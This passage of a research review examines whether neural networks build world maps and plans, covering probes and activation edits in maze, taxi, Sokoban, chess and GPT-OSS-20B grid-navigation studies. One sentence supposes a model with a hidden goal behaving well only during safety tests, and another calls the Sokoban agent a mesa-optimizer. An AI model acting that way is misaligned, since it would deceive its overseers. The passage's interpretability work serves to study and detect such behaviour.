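*Connections between cells* are the most informative thing to test for in a maze, because they change from one maze to the next. The wall probes would work on any model that reads mazes on the same grid, once they are retrained on that model's activations. The features do not transfer between models, as Stan's and Terry's different codes show. Tracing the heads requires a token that closes each connection. In an open grid, every pair of neighbours is connected, so a connection score would measure little beyond knowledge of the grid's edges. The equivalent test for the taxi model is the street-probing test.

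*Coordinates* are easier to test for in other models, since a linear probe can be trained to find them in any model of a space with known geometry. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) takes a related approach to grid maps in a language-model agent. Its scores are not directly comparable with the taxi model's, because the taxi model's higher R² comes from averaging over many visits to each intersection, which raised even an untrained network's score. Coordinates also leave out walls, since a wall between two neighbouring cells does not change the coordinates of either. Neither study edited the coordinates to test whether the network uses them.

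*Dependence on past directions* transfers worst. The maze prompts contain no directions. In the taxi rides, nearly every token is a direction, and the network also stores the current position at those tokens, so setting them to zero would erase both the directions and the position. Beckmann and colleagues had to remove the two separately.

### Is this independent confirmation of the taxi result?

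Baumgartner and colleagues conclude that exploration produces maps and goal-directed training produces narrower strategies, which fits the difference between the random-walk and shortest-path taxi models. The agreement has some value because the two studies have different weaknesses, so neither the number of examples nor the amount of training can explain both results. The random-walk taxi model trained on more distinct rides but fewer tokens than the noisy shortest-path model. The grid models each trained on a million examples, but the exploring model predicted about 240 million steps in total, compared with roughly 48 million cells for the shortest-path model.

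But the studies test slightly different claims. The taxi network stores one whole city in its weights, while a grid model works out a 16-cell grid from each prompt and has less than a tenth as many weights. The taxi models all learned to predict every token of a ride. The goal-directed grid models learned to predict only the answer, so the random walks in the further training appeared only as input. This may be why the model that received that training kept relying on directions. Training a model to predict both the walk and the shortest path would separate the effect of the walks from the effect of the training objective.

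The internal evidence does not closely match the grid study's either. In the shortest-path taxi model, erasing past positions lowered the accuracy of reading the current one from 19 to 9 per cent, and in the noisy model from 21 to 2 per cent. The little these models encode about their current position thus seems to depend partly on earlier positions, as in the random-walk models. The goal-directed models in the grid study appeared instead to keep returning to the list of directions.

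The maze models are a more serious problem for the general claim, because Jirpy, Stan and Terry all learned from shortest paths and all represent the maze's connections. A better account may be that a network builds a map when its predictions require one. In a maze, the shortest path depends on where the walls are. In an open grid, the moves between two cells add up to the displacement between them, and any route that covers that displacement without doubling back is a shortest path, although the model still has to find the names of the cells along the way. The shortest-path taxi models could likewise rely mostly on their compass.

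Adding walls to the four-by-four grids would test this. Displacement would no longer be enough to find the shortest path, so the goal-directed models should begin to represent which cells connect. If they still relied on past directions at every layer, the case that exploration itself matters would be much stronger.

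## Plans inside networks that play Sokoban and chess

A network can have an accurate map and still choose each step without working out the ones that follow. Some of the best evidence of networks looking further ahead comes from Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle game. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied a Sokoban agent in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*. They define planning as forming plans (sequences of possible future actions), evaluating them by predicting their consequences, and acting under their influence. The taxi model's goal compass doesn't meet this definition because it represents none of the steps on the way to the goal.

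### An agent with no built-in model of the game

In Sokoban, the player has to push four boxes onto four targets on an eight-by-eight grid with walls. The player can't pull boxes, so a box in a corner stays there, and one wrong push can make the level unsolvable. Playing well often means avoiding a push that looks helpful but causes problems many moves later.

The agent learned by reinforcement learning, in which a network tries actions and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. It gained 1 point for pushing a box onto a target and 10 for completing the level, and lost a little for every step. Some game-playing systems, such as MuZero, use an explicit model of the game to search through possible continuations before each move. The Sokoban agent has no such model and no search program, so researchers call it *model-free*. If it plans, it must have learned to do so inside the network.

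Guez and colleagues, who introduced this type of agent in 2019, argued that it plans, partly because it solves more levels when it has to wait before its first move. But this evidence is only behavioural, and complicated rules of thumb might produce the same effect.

The agent's network is a Deep Repeated ConvLSTM, or DRC. Each of its three layers keeps 32 numbers for every square of the board and carries them over from one moment to the next. Each square's numbers depend mostly on those of neighbouring squares, but a shortcut spreads some information across the whole board. The network runs through all three layers three times before each move, and each run is called a tick. After Bush and colleagues trained it for 250 million moves, it solved 97.3 per cent of new levels of the kind it had trained on.

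### Reading a route one square at a time

Because the network's activations keep the layout of the board, the researchers guessed that it might store a plan in the same layout. They defined two indicators for every square:

- *Agent approach direction* is the direction from which the agent will next enter the square, or "never" if it will not enter it again.
- *Box push direction* is the direction in which the agent will next push a box off the square, or "never" if it will not do so again.

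Suppose the agent will push a box two squares to the right and then one square up. The box's current square and the next one get the label "right", and the square after that gets "up". Together, the labels trace the box's route across the board. They describe what the agent does later, so the researchers had to let it finish each level before labelling the earlier moments.

They then trained linear probes to predict the labels. The smallest probe receives only the 32 numbers for the square in question and has 160 weights. A larger one also receives the numbers for the eight surrounding squares. For a baseline, the researchers trained probes of both sizes on the raw board. They scored the probes by macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for the five labels, because most squares are "never" squares and a probe could get high accuracy by always giving that answer. Averaging the scores that Bush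 and colleagues report for each label gives these results for layer 3:

| What the probe receives | Agent approach direction | Box push direction |
|---|---|---|
| Activations, one square | 0.85 | 0.87 |
| Raw board, one square | 0.23 | 0.25 |
| Activations, three-by-three patch | 0.90 | 0.94 |
| Raw board, three-by-three patch | 0.46 | 0.52 |

The one-square baseline is low because the raw input for a square records which of seven things is there, such as a wall or a box, so the probe can only pick one label for each. The network's activations for the same square also draw on the rest of the board. The gap between the two scores therefore shows that the network has combined information from several squares, but not that it has worked out a route. The baseline score roughly doubles when the probe is also given the neighbouring squares.

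A stricter baseline, like the one Garg computed for Othello, would use a simple rule based on the whole board, such as pushing each box along the shortest path to the nearest target. On easy levels, that rule might predict much of what the agent does.

The researchers also tested whether the agent stores its plan as a list of upcoming actions. They trained larger probes, with 10,240 weights and access to a whole layer, to predict the agent's action up to ten steps ahead. These probes beat their baseline only slightly, so the plan seems to be organized by location rather than by time.

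### What the agent does with extra time

To watch plans form, Bush and colleagues made the agent stand still for the first five steps of 1,000 levels, which gave it 15 extra ticks. The probes' scores for both indicators rose over these ticks even though the board did not change, so the improvement must come from computation inside the network.

The rising score is limited evidence that the agent uses the time to look further ahead. The labels record what the agent later did, whether or not it was wise, so the score would also rise for any process that settles gradually on a decision. Better evidence comes from levels purpose-built around a corridor. One box and its target lie at the far end, and another target lies at the entrance with a box beside it. Pushing that box onto its target earns a point immediately but blocks the corridor.

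The agent needed more time to avoid the trap when the corridor was longer. To solve at least half the levels, it needed no waiting steps for corridors of 2 squares, two for corridors of 10 and three for corridors of 14. In the examples the researchers examined, the decoded route grew backwards from the far end, and the plan for the first box changed once the route reached the entrance. We would expect this if the network extends its plan by a few squares per tick.

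The researchers also changed some levels during play. When they added a wall across the planned route, the agent formed a new route around it. When they removed a wall to open a shorter route, the agent sometimes switched and sometimes kept the old one. The researchers suggest that the network may treat some routes as complete and stop working on them. These cases are consistent with the agent evaluating its plans, but the researchers hand-picked them and gave no success rate.

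### Making the agent take the longer route

To test whether the plans affect behaviour, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route and a long one. In 100 per cent of these levels the unedited agent should prefer the short route, since every step costs points, and it did so by default. The researchers then edited the activations with the probes' own weights. If *g* is the activation for a square and *w_k* is the probe's weight vector for label *k*, the edited activation is

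*g* + *w_k*.

At every step, the researchers added the vector for "never" to the squares on the short route. They also added a direction vector to the first square of the long route until the agent had taken that step. An edit succeeded if the agent completed the level by the long route. They tested 200 levels in which the agent had to choose a route for itself and 200 in which it had to choose one for a box. As a control, they used vectors from untrained, random probes, scaled to a similar length.

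| Layer edited | Agent's route, trained probes | Agent's route, random probes | Box's route, trained probes | Box's route, random probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

At layer 3, the random probes' average success rate for the agent's route was 27.8 per cent, with a standard deviation of 37.9 points across five probes, so some must have worked far more often than others. Disturbing the short route in almost any way may sometimes be enough to make the agent leave it. The box results at layer 3 are more convincing in this respect, because random edits there hardly ever worked.

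These edits don't show how much of a plan the network uses. An agent that only avoided squares marked "never" and followed a nearby arrow would pass the test without looking ahead. Removing the "never" marks did lower the success rate, much more for the agent's route than for the box's.

Another experiment comes closer to showing that the agent's representation of a later move affects what it does now. The researchers used 200 levels with a corridor trap, none of which the agent solved without extra time. Solving them requires pushing a box beside the corridor's entrance out of the way before going in. The researchers edited only the entrance square, adding the vector for the agent entering that square on its way into the corridor. At layer 2, this led the agent to solve most of the levels, even though the edit did not directly specify anything about the box. Editing the box's direction at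 the same layer worked no better than a random edit.

### When plans appear in training

Bush and colleagues saved a checkpoint every million moves for the first 50 million moves of training, a fifth of the full run. At each checkpoint, they let the agent play, labelled the squares according to what that version of the agent did, and trained new probes. They needed new probes because the labels change as the agent's behaviour changes, but retraining makes it harder to tell whether a higher score is due to the network or the probe.

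Bush and colleagues also gave each checkpoint 1,000 medium-difficulty levels and counted how many more it solved with five waiting steps than without. Checkpoints with higher probe scores tended to gain more from waiting, and the correlation was strong. They take this as further evidence that the agent uses these representations to plan.

If the agent had benefited from extra time long before the probes could read its routes, the result would have counted against the claim that those routes are the source of the benefit. But two measures that both improve during training will correlate anyway, as with the taxi model's decoding and route scores, and fifty checkpoints from one run are not fifty independent cases. The evidence would be stronger if an unusually large rise in the probe score between two checkpoints came with an unusually large rise in the benefit from extra time.

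The probe's labels also change during training, because they are the agent's own future moves. An untrained agent behaves erratically, so its moves are hard to predict from any information. As it becomes competent, its behaviour becomes more regular, and a probe's score could rise even if the network represented its plans no better than before. Retraining the raw-board baseline at each checkpoint would show how much of the increase comes from this greater regularity.

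A second comparison is closer to the proposed mechanism because it concerns what the network does with the extra time. For every checkpoint, the researchers measured how much the probe score improved between the first and last of the 15 extra ticks. Checkpoints whose plans improved more during the wait also tended to solve more extra levels. As in the first comparison, this correlation could reflect a common upward trend. The evidence also lacks interventions across checkpoints. Editing the routes at successive checkpoints would show whether the agent could represent a route before it used one, as may have happened with position in the taxi model.

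Another training run shows why the benefit from waiting is an imperfect measure of planning. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) trained a similar agent for two billion moves. Most of the benefit appeared within the first 70 million. After about 200 million, the benefit levelled off on hard levels and slowly shrank on medium ones. Taufeeque and colleagues suspect that the network had learned when to take extra time on its own, so forced waiting added less.

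Bush and colleagues trained one network with a single layer that runs nine times per move and another with nine layers that each run once. Probes could read planned routes from both, but five waiting steps helped the single-layer network solve only 0.8 per cent more of the medium levels, compared with 5.3 per cent for the nine-layer network. Only a few late layers of the nine-layer network represented the routes well. Editing the box's route worked much better at layer 6 than at layer 8, even though the probes were slightly more accurate at layer 8. A comparison that fixed one layer in advance could have missed the plan.

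The researchers found preliminary signs of planning even in a ResNet, which runs its 24 blocks once, in order, and carries nothing over from one move to the next. Probes for the boxes' routes improved until about block 10, and probes for the agent's route improved until about block 16. This suggests that the network computes where the boxes should go before it computes how the agent will reach them.

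### Walking in circles to gain time

The agent trained by Taufeeque and colleagues sometimes walks in a circle without touching a box, even though it loses points with every step. Most of these walks begin in the first five steps of a level. The researchers suspected that the agent was gaining time to complete its plan, and tested this with probes for the boxes' routes.

On hard levels, the probe's F1 score was 51 per cent at the start of a circle, compared with 68 per cent at matched moments in other games. It then rose by 0.96 percentage points per step inside circles and 0.60 outside them. This faster rise is only weak evidence that circling gives the agent time to plan, because a poor plan has more room to improve. But when the researchers made the agent wait for six steps at the start, about three quarters of the early circles disappeared. They also retrained the agent with the option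 of standing still, at a smaller penalty than moving, and it often stood still instead of circling. The circles therefore seem to serve mostly as thinking time, which nobody could have established from the probe scores alone.

### Harder levels and better-chosen edits

Taufeeque and colleagues also tested whether edits to the plan work on ordinary hard levels, which were not designed to offer two routes. They changed the direction represented at one square and checked whether the agent moved in the new direction.

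Editing a box's direction worked in 49.3 per cent of cases, and editing the agent's own direction in only 7.1 per cent. The edits failed partly because the test often required a push that would make the level unsolvable, and the agent tended not to make those pushes. When the researchers tried all three alternative directions and counted a success if any of them worked, the rates rose to 82.5 per cent for boxes and 20.7 per cent for the agent. The network might check a proposed push against the rest of its plan, or the unedited squares might still have carried the old plan and outweighed the edit.

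The low rate for the agent's own direction does not contradict the 98.8 per cent that Bush and colleagues achieved, because the two figures measure very different things. Bush and colleagues edited a whole route and repeated the edits at every step, in levels where the alternative was a reasonable choice.

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, then looked for the plan without probes. Each of the network's three layers keeps 32 numbers for every square of the board. A channel is one of these numbers tracked across all the squares, so the network has 96 channels. The researchers inspected all 96 and found 59 that carry parts of the plan, which they call path channels. If a channel for "box moves right" is strongly active on a square, the agent will push a box right from that square.

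To see whether the network needs these channels, the researchers erased what each had carried over from the previous step and let the network recompute it from the current board. Doing this to the 59 path channels lowered the share of levels solved by 57.6 per cent, compared with 10.5 per cent for the other 37 channels. Because the groups differ in size, they also did this to 37 randomly chosen path channels, which lowered the share by 41.3 per cent.

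Editing the path channels changed the agent's next action more reliably than editing along the earlier probes' directions:

| What the researchers edited | Action changed as intended |
|---|---|
| Box path channels | 86.3% |
| Box direction, with a probe | 82.5% |
| Agent path channels | 53.2% |
| Agent direction, with a probe | 20.7% |
| Channels for the next action | 98.9–99.7% |

Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that probes find a predictive representation rather than a causal one, because probes also give weight to channels that merely correlate with the plan. This is well supported for the agent's movements. For boxes, the two methods differ by less than 4 points, which is within the margins of error, and they may have been tested on levels of different difficulty. The next-action channels have very high rates, but they sit just before the output, so even a very effective edit there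 provides little evidence about planning.

Bush and colleagues' indicators label only the *next* push, so when two boxes have to cross the same square in different directions, the label can record only one of the pushes. Path channels also represent the later push. The network keeps it in separate long-term channels and moves it to a short-term channel once the first box has passed.

### How a route takes shape

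Because the plan sits in identifiable channels, the researchers could read from the network's weights how one part of it produces another. A route develops roughly as follows:

1. The network activates path channels next to boxes, targets and the agent.
2. Small grids of weights, called kernels, pass this activation on to the next square, working forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. Continuing straight on gets more weight than turning, so routes turn mainly when the way ahead is blocked.
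3. Walls produce negative activation. The same kernels carry it back along the route and weaken the steps that led there, which lets another route take over.
4. Where two short-term routes compete for a square, each suppresses the other, and the slightly stronger one wins.

In one level, a route that started from a target went up a passage, turned and hit a wall. Negative activation then spread back towards the junction, and the network found the correct route through the other branch. When the researchers forced the activation at the wall to be positive, the network kept the blocked route and planned a path through the wall. In another level with two equally good routes, removing the weights that let the routes suppress each other left both active. These edits target particular steps of the algorithm, so they are better evidence that the network uses it than pictures of routes growing across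 a board.

An automatic labelling method found similar channels and kernels in four other networks with different random seeds. The Sokoban result therefore depends less on a single training run than the dates in the taxi study do, although all the networks share an architecture that suits plans laid out on a grid.

### Does the agent evaluate its plans?

There is strong evidence that the agent forms plans and acts on them. Whether it also evaluates them is more debatable and depends on what evaluation requires.

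The 2024 study defined search as generating several plans, evaluating their predicted outcomes and choosing the one with the highest value. Taufeeque and colleagues looked for a representation of each plan's value and could not find one. The benefit from waiting also did not match the amount of work A\*, a standard search algorithm, has to do on the same levels. They concluded, with low confidence, that the agent does not search in this sense.

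The reverse-engineering a year later showed that the network holds competing routes at the same time, weakens those that hit obstacles and selects one. The paper compares the path activations to a value function, which estimates how much reward an action will lead to, and calls the agent a *mesa-optimizer*, a trained system that itself pursues goals through internal optimisation.

The comparison between path activations and a value function is loose, as the researchers partly acknowledge. The agent loses points with every step, so a value function would be lower for a long route than for a short one, but the path activations don't reflect length. The agent usually takes the shorter route because that route connects box and target first, and the researchers used this to make it choose the longer of two routes. The network therefore checks whether a route is possible and chooses the first workable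 one, without evaluating how good each finished plan is.

Checking whether a route is possible still involves predicting consequences, and in Sokoban it tells a player most of what they need to know. The agent seems to meet Bush and colleagues' definition of planning, but someone who reserves the word for comparing the outcomes of complete alternatives could accept every experimental result and still disagree.

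### Chess concepts during AlphaZero's training

AlphaZero, a DeepMind system that learned chess by playing against itself, combines a neural network with an explicit search program. The network suggests moves and estimates who is winning, and the search uses these suggestions to explore continuations. Since the search looks ahead by design, good play by the whole system does not show what the network has learned.

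McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, trained probes for human chess concepts at every layer of the network and at successive stages of training. The probes came to detect many of the concepts, and the researchers report that these concepts developed with remarkable consistency. But the probes tended to recover them incompletely, so the network's knowledge overlaps with the human concepts but does not match them exactly.

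This design avoids one difficulty of the Sokoban study. A chess concept, such as whether a king is in check, depends only on the position, so the right answer is the same for every checkpoint. A probe's score on a fixed set of positions therefore cannot rise just because the player has become more predictable. However, being able to read a concept from a network does not show that the network has a plan.

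In *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance*, Lovering, Forde and colleagues (2022) studied AlphaZero on another board game, Hex. They used probes to test whether the network encodes a concept, and prepared board positions to test whether the system can use that concept to win. Performance on these positions improved about halfway through training. One of the concepts was the "bridge", in which two pieces are safely connected although they do not touch. The researchers suggest that the network first learned partial information about bridges and could act on it only from about 60 per cent of the way through training.

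The full system with search passed these tests earlier in training than the network did on its own, so when "AlphaZero" acquired a concept depends on whether the name refers to the network or the full system. Even at the end of training, AlphaZero made moves that could not affect the game in a quarter of the relevant tests. Training may have done little to discourage such moves, because wasting moves once the outcome is settled does not prevent a win.

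Probes for human concepts also miss concepts that humans haven't named. In *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomasev and colleagues (2023) used AlphaZero's training history to select complex positions and extracted new concepts from its activations. They kept only concepts that they could teach to another AI agent, then had four of the world's top grandmasters study positions that illustrated them. Probing for familiar concepts during training shows when human ideas appear in the network, but those ideas may not explain its strength.

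### Look-ahead in a chess network without search

Leela Chess Zero is a chess engine built on the AlphaZero design. Its network plays well even without the engine's search program, so it may have learned to look ahead internally. A network might choose a knight fork because it has computed the moves that follow, or only because forks are often good moves.

Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) tried to distinguish these possibilities in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*. The network is a transformer that treats each of the 64 squares as a token, so researchers can examine the activations for one square at a time. It has 15 layers and about 109 million weights, according to a follow-up paper, *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025).

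The main tool is patching, in which researchers copy the activation for one square from a run on an altered position into a run on the original one. Suppose the best line of play involves a capture on a particular square two moves from now. If patching that square changes the network's preference for its first move, that preference depends on information stored at the square. The original Leela also receives earlier board positions, which would make altered positions awkward to construct, so Jenner and colleagues adapted it to use only the current board. The adapted version plays equally well.

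Jenner and colleagues conclude that Leela uses look-ahead in certain positions. As Bush and colleagues point out, that claim is narrower than planning. A network could represent one later move and use it without comparing alternatives or revising a line that fails. The patching test also needs controls, because a square where a capture will happen later often matters already, for example if a piece there is under attack. A large effect at that square is evidence of look-ahead only if it exceeds the effect at squares that matter equally for the current position.

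The chess result is less surprising than the Sokoban one because Leela learned to predict moves that a search program chose after looking ahead, and representing later moves helps it do so. The Sokoban agent's training included no examples of search.

Even a network that looks ahead may not act on the result. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) argues that in Leela, learned priors about which moves are usually good can override look-ahead. The training method may help these priors persist. The search first explores moves to which the network assigns a high probability, so a good move with a low probability may be explored little in the games from which the network learns.

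## Beliefs, goals and plans in a language model navigating a grid

Most of the networks discussed so far were trained on one kind of task, such as taxi rides or Sokoban levels. A general language model can also navigate if its prompt describes the surroundings and the goal. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal and colleagues tested GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI model with public weights that reasons in text before it answers. They had it move through small grids and tried to read its map, goal and plan from its activations.

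They give two reasons for looking inside the model. A model may pursue a goal but lack the ability to reach it, so failure does not show that the goal is absent. Good behaviour can also mislead, because a model with a different goal might behave as its developers want whenever that helps it, for example during a safety test. The grid experiments mainly address the first problem, since nobody gave this model a hidden goal.

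### Routes and a useless key

The prompt shows the whole grid as text, with one token per cell, and marks the walls, the agent and the goal. The model reasons briefly and outputs one move, then receives the updated grid. When Arghal and colleagues hid parts of the grid, GPT-OSS-20B and the stronger GPT-5.1-Thinking both retraced their steps needlessly and headed for known dead ends. The researchers therefore kept the whole grid visible, so that poor memory or exploration would not make the model's goals harder to study.

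The grids ranged from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 cells, and from open rooms to mazes without loops. On the smallest grids, 97.3 per cent of moves lay on a shortest route, compared with 78.7 per cent on the largest. The model made no mistakes in open rooms, but in mazes only 66.6 per cent of its moves were optimal. Rotating or mirroring a grid, or swapping start and goal, made no significant difference, so the model does not seem to depend on a bias towards any one direction.

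In another test, the agent needed a key to open a door on the way to the goal, and it succeeded every time. The researchers then removed the door, which made the key useless. The model still picked up the key in 17 per cent of runs, and 75 per cent of its suboptimal moves were towards the key. The researchers suspect that the model associates keys with progress because keys usually matter in games. But in the prompt for these tests, they also explained how keys work and stressed that the agent must collect one before opening a door, so the instructions may have led the model to the key. Removing those instructions would help distinguish between the two explanations.

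A third layout had two equally short routes, one with a useless key on it. The model collected the key in 67.3 per cent of runs. It reached the goal in 71.4 per cent of runs with the key present and 75.5 per cent without it. With about 100 runs in each condition, chance could easily produce a gap of 4 points.

### Reading the grid from the end of the prompt

To decode the map, the researchers took activations from the end of the prompt, before the model began to reason, mostly at layer 15. A probe receives an activation *h* and the coordinates (*x*, *y*) of one cell and classifies the cell as agent, goal, wall, open space or padding outside the grid. Doing this for every cell produces a map, which they treat as the model's beliefs about the grid. On 11-by-11 grids, a nonlinear probe was 75.7 per cent accurate and a linear one was 39.1 per cent accurate.

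Arghal and colleagues infer that the model encodes the grid nonlinearly, but the design of the linear probe could produce this gap by itself. Its score for class *k* is

*w_k* · *h* + *a_k* *x* + *b_k* *y* + *c_k*.

A change in *h* raises or lowers this score by the same amount in every cell. The probe therefore cannot match "the goal is in column 7" with "this cell is in column 7", even if *h* contains the goal's coordinates in the simplest linear form. The nonlinear probe can match them. The Othello studies avoided this problem by training a separate probe for each square.

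The probe's 75.7 per cent accuracy should also be compared with a baseline. In the sample grids, walls fill the outer ring, which is 40 of the 121 cells in an 11-by-11 grid. A rule that marks the ring as wall and everything else as open would be right for about 98 per cent of cells in an open room, and about 72 per cent in a maze with the usual layout of 25 cells joined by 24 passages. Averaged over the different wall densities, this rule would probably be more accurate than the probe without using any activations.

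The probe can do worse than such a rule because the researchers repeated the rarer training examples until every class was equally common, although a grid has only one agent and one goal. If an activation leaves five cells equally likely to be the goal, a probe trained this way will tend to label all five as the goal. Its labels then always include the true goal (perfect recall), but only one in five is correct (20 per cent precision). The actual results follow this pattern, with recall of 72 to 100 per cent for the agent and 83 to 99 per cent for the goal but low precision for both. The blur on the decoded maps may therefore come partly from the probe rather than from the model.

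The evidence is better when the probe has to choose one cell. Even on 15-by-15 grids, its best guesses for the agent and the goal were on average less than two steps from their true positions. Always guessing the centre would miss by about 6.5 steps on average if positions were spread evenly over the inner cells. The activations at the end of the prompt therefore contain the approximate positions of the agent and the goal. Walls are harder to decode. Separate probes for the length of the shortest route to the goal were off by about three steps, and their R² never exceeded 0.47.

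After the model reasoned, the accuracy of the decoded map fell from 75 to 60 per cent, and the agent and goal became harder to locate. The researchers suggest that reasoning reorganises the representation around the next move. But the model may not have lost any information about the grid, since the grid remains in the prompt and later tokens can attend to it.

### Judging moves by the decoded map

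Arghal and colleagues tested whether the model's mistakes are sensible moves on an inaccurate map. At each step, they decoded a map, placed the agent and the goal in their most probable cells, and found the best moves on that map. *Recovery* is the share of moves that were suboptimal on the true grid but optimal on the decoded map.

| Grids | Moves optimal on true grid | Moves optimal on decoded map | Recovery |
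|---|---|---|---|
| 7 by 7 | 97.3% | 90.1% | 48.3% |
| 11 by 11 | 84.1% | 77.3% | 74.2% |
| 15 by 15 | 78.7% | 78.5% | 60.1% |
| Few inner walls (density 0.2) | 94.5% | 89.1% | 88.4% |
| Mazes without loops (density 1) | 66.6% | 65.8% | 37.4% |

Recovery averages 57.9 per cent over the five grid sizes. The researchers conclude that inaccurate representations, rather than a lack of goal-directedness, account for a substantial share of the failures. But they don't report how much recovery to expect by chance, and an imprecise map can make a mistaken move look correct by accident.

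Suppose the goal is four columns to the right of the agent, in the same row of an open room. Only "right" is optimal, but the model moves down. This mistake counts as recovered if the probe places the goal one row too low, because moving down would then be optimal, but not if the probe places it one row too high. Probe errors of one row, up or down at random, would therefore recover half of such mistakes even if the errors were unrelated to why the model moved down. This may help explain why recovery is highest on grids with few walls.

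A decoded map unrelated to the true one would usually make one or two of the four moves optimal, and so recover 25 to 50 per cent of mistakes by chance. A more accurate map should recover fewer this way, but the decoded maps are probably least accurate on the difficult grids where the model makes most of its mistakes.

The reverse statistic helps to judge the result. Of the moves that were suboptimal on the decoded map, 86.6 per cent were optimal on the true grid at size 7 by 7, and 61.1 per cent at 15 by 15. Combining these figures with the table shows which map the moves fit when the two disagree:

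| Grid size | All moves that are optimal only on the decoded map | All moves that are optimal only on the true grid |
|---|---|---|
| 7 by 7 | 1.3% | 8.6% |
| 15 by 15 | 12.8% | 13.1% |

If the model acted on exactly the map that the probe decodes, its moves should fit that map when it and the true grid disagree. In these cases, the moves mostly fit the true grid on small grids and are evenly divided between the two on large ones. On the large grids, 12.8 per cent of all moves are optimal only on the decoded map, compared with the 5 to 11 per cent expected from an unrelated map. This suggests that the decoded maps explain some mistakes, though probably a share well below the recovery figure.

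The researchers also counted a move as correct if it was optimal for any of the 3, 5 or 10 most probable placements of the agent and goal. This made accuracy higher than it was on the true grid. However, accuracy would tend to rise with any larger set of placements, so this result needs to be compared with results for random nearby placements.

A control for the main test would apply the probe's placement errors from other grids of the same size and density to the true grid, then recalculate recovery. If recovery stayed near 58 per cent, the decoded maps would not explain particular mistakes. Any drop from that figure would estimate the share of mistakes that follow from what the model represents.

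### Predicting ten moves at once

To look for plans, the researchers trained a small transformer to predict the model's next ten moves from the activations at three tokens. This decoder predicts all ten moves at once. If it predicted each move partly from its own earlier predictions, it might learn that a route going right tends to keep going right, and so produce a plausible route that the activations do not encode.

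The score is the proportion of routes for which the first *N* predicted moves are all correct. Random guessing would score 0.25^*N*. Before the model reasoned, a two-layer decoder predicted the next move correctly in 41.5 per cent of cases and the first five in 7.3 per cent, compared with 25 and 0.1 per cent for guessing. After the model reasoned, the decoder's accuracy for the next move rose to 66.5 per cent. It did better than before on sequences of up to four moves, but worse on longer ones. Arghal and colleagues suggest that reasoning strengthens the representation of the next move but weakens that of the longer route.

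The effect is smaller with a one-layer decoder, whose accuracy for the next move rose only from 45.5 to 50.6 per cent. The researchers note that by the end of its reasoning the model gives its chosen move a probability close to 1, yet even the more accurate decoder identifies that move only 66.5 per cent of the time. Because the decoder misses so much about the next move, its results cannot show that information about later moves has disappeared.

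Random guessing is also too weak a baseline, because real routes are regular. Suppose first moves are spread evenly over the four directions and each later move repeats the one before it 60 per cent of the time. Always predicting five moves in one fixed direction would then be right 0.25 × 0.6⁴, or 3.2 per cent, of the time. The decoder's 7.3 per cent is about twice that, compared with about seventy times the rate for random guessing. A stricter baseline would predict the route from the positions of the agent and goal alone.

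A four-layer decoder did not consistently beat the two-layer one. The researchers take this as evidence that the decoder is not solving the grid itself. But they trained the larger decoder on only 3,000 routes, so it may have overfitted.

Even a decoder that perfectly predicted the model's later moves would not establish that the model plans them. The model reasons again before every move, so it may choose a later move only when it gets there. If the goal is far to the right in an open room, its position alone predicts several moves to the right, much as the taxi model's compass would. Establishing planning would require editing the model's representation of a later step, as researchers have done in language models that write rhymes.

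### Patching one layer or all of them

Arghal and colleagues ran a preliminary test of whether the model's internal activations affect its moves. They made pairs of 7-by-7 grids that differed in the position of the agent or the goal and had no optimal move in common. They then copied activations from the model's run on one grid into its run on the other, either at the grid tokens or at the tokens the probes had read. Patching a single layer never changed the model's move in 456 runs. Patching all layers at once did change the move, but only at the grid tokens or at the token just before the answer.

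The successful patches reveal little about the decoded map. Replacing every layer's activations at the grid tokens is almost the same as giving the model the other grid, and replacing them just before the answer copies a decision the model has already computed. The failed patches do not prove that the model does not use the map, because after an edit at the end of the prompt, the model can still read the original grid while it reasons. In Othello-GPT, too, editing one layer was not enough, but editing several layers was.

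No experiment has yet changed only the decoded goal location, across several layers, to test whether the agent heads for the new location. So although positions and upcoming moves can be decoded from GPT-OSS-20B, it is not yet known whether the model causally uses them.

### What a task requires a model to represent

One possible reason why walls are harder to read than the goal is that a model may represent only what its task requires. Li, Cao and Cheung (2024), in *Do LLMs Build World Representations?*, developed this idea with definitions from reinforcement learning. They distinguish kinds of abstraction by which states of the world a representation can treat as the same:

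- A *general abstraction* merges two states only if every action brings the same reward and leads to the same merged states with the same probabilities. It keeps enough information to predict what will happen.
- A *Q\*-irrelevant abstraction* merges states *s₁* and *s₂* if *Q\**(*s₁*, *a*) = *Q\**(*s₂*, *a*) for every action *a*. *Q\** is the highest total reward the agent can expect after taking that action. This abstraction keeps the value of each move but not the means to predict its effects.
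- A *π\*-irrelevant abstraction* merges states that call for the same best action, and may discard everything else.

A wall in a far corner of a grid matters for the general abstraction, but usually not for the other two. If Arghal and colleagues are right, reasoning moves the representation towards the last kind.

Li, Cao and Cheung tested language models on a text task in which an agent moves objects between containers to reach a desired arrangement. Llama 2 with 13 billion weights succeeded in 3.1 per cent of cases with only examples in its prompt, and in 88.3 per cent after fine-tuning on the task. The researchers trained probes for facts at each level and rescaled the scores so that guessing from answer frequencies gives 0 and perfect reading gives 100.

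Models that performed reasonably well tended to retain goal-oriented facts, such as which object to handle next, rather than the facts needed to predict how the world would change. Models that performed almost at random did not retain any kind of abstraction well. This evidence comes only from probes of the models' internals.

The same distinction affects how to interpret Othello-GPT. Li, Cao and Cheung point out that the legal moves reveal most of the current board, so a network trained to predict legal moves needs most of the board for that task alone. A successful board probe therefore doesn't show whether the network has a general world model or a goal-oriented one. Rofin and colleagues' work on squares that have no effect on the next move comes closer to distinguishing the two.

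### Maps that a model builds but barely uses

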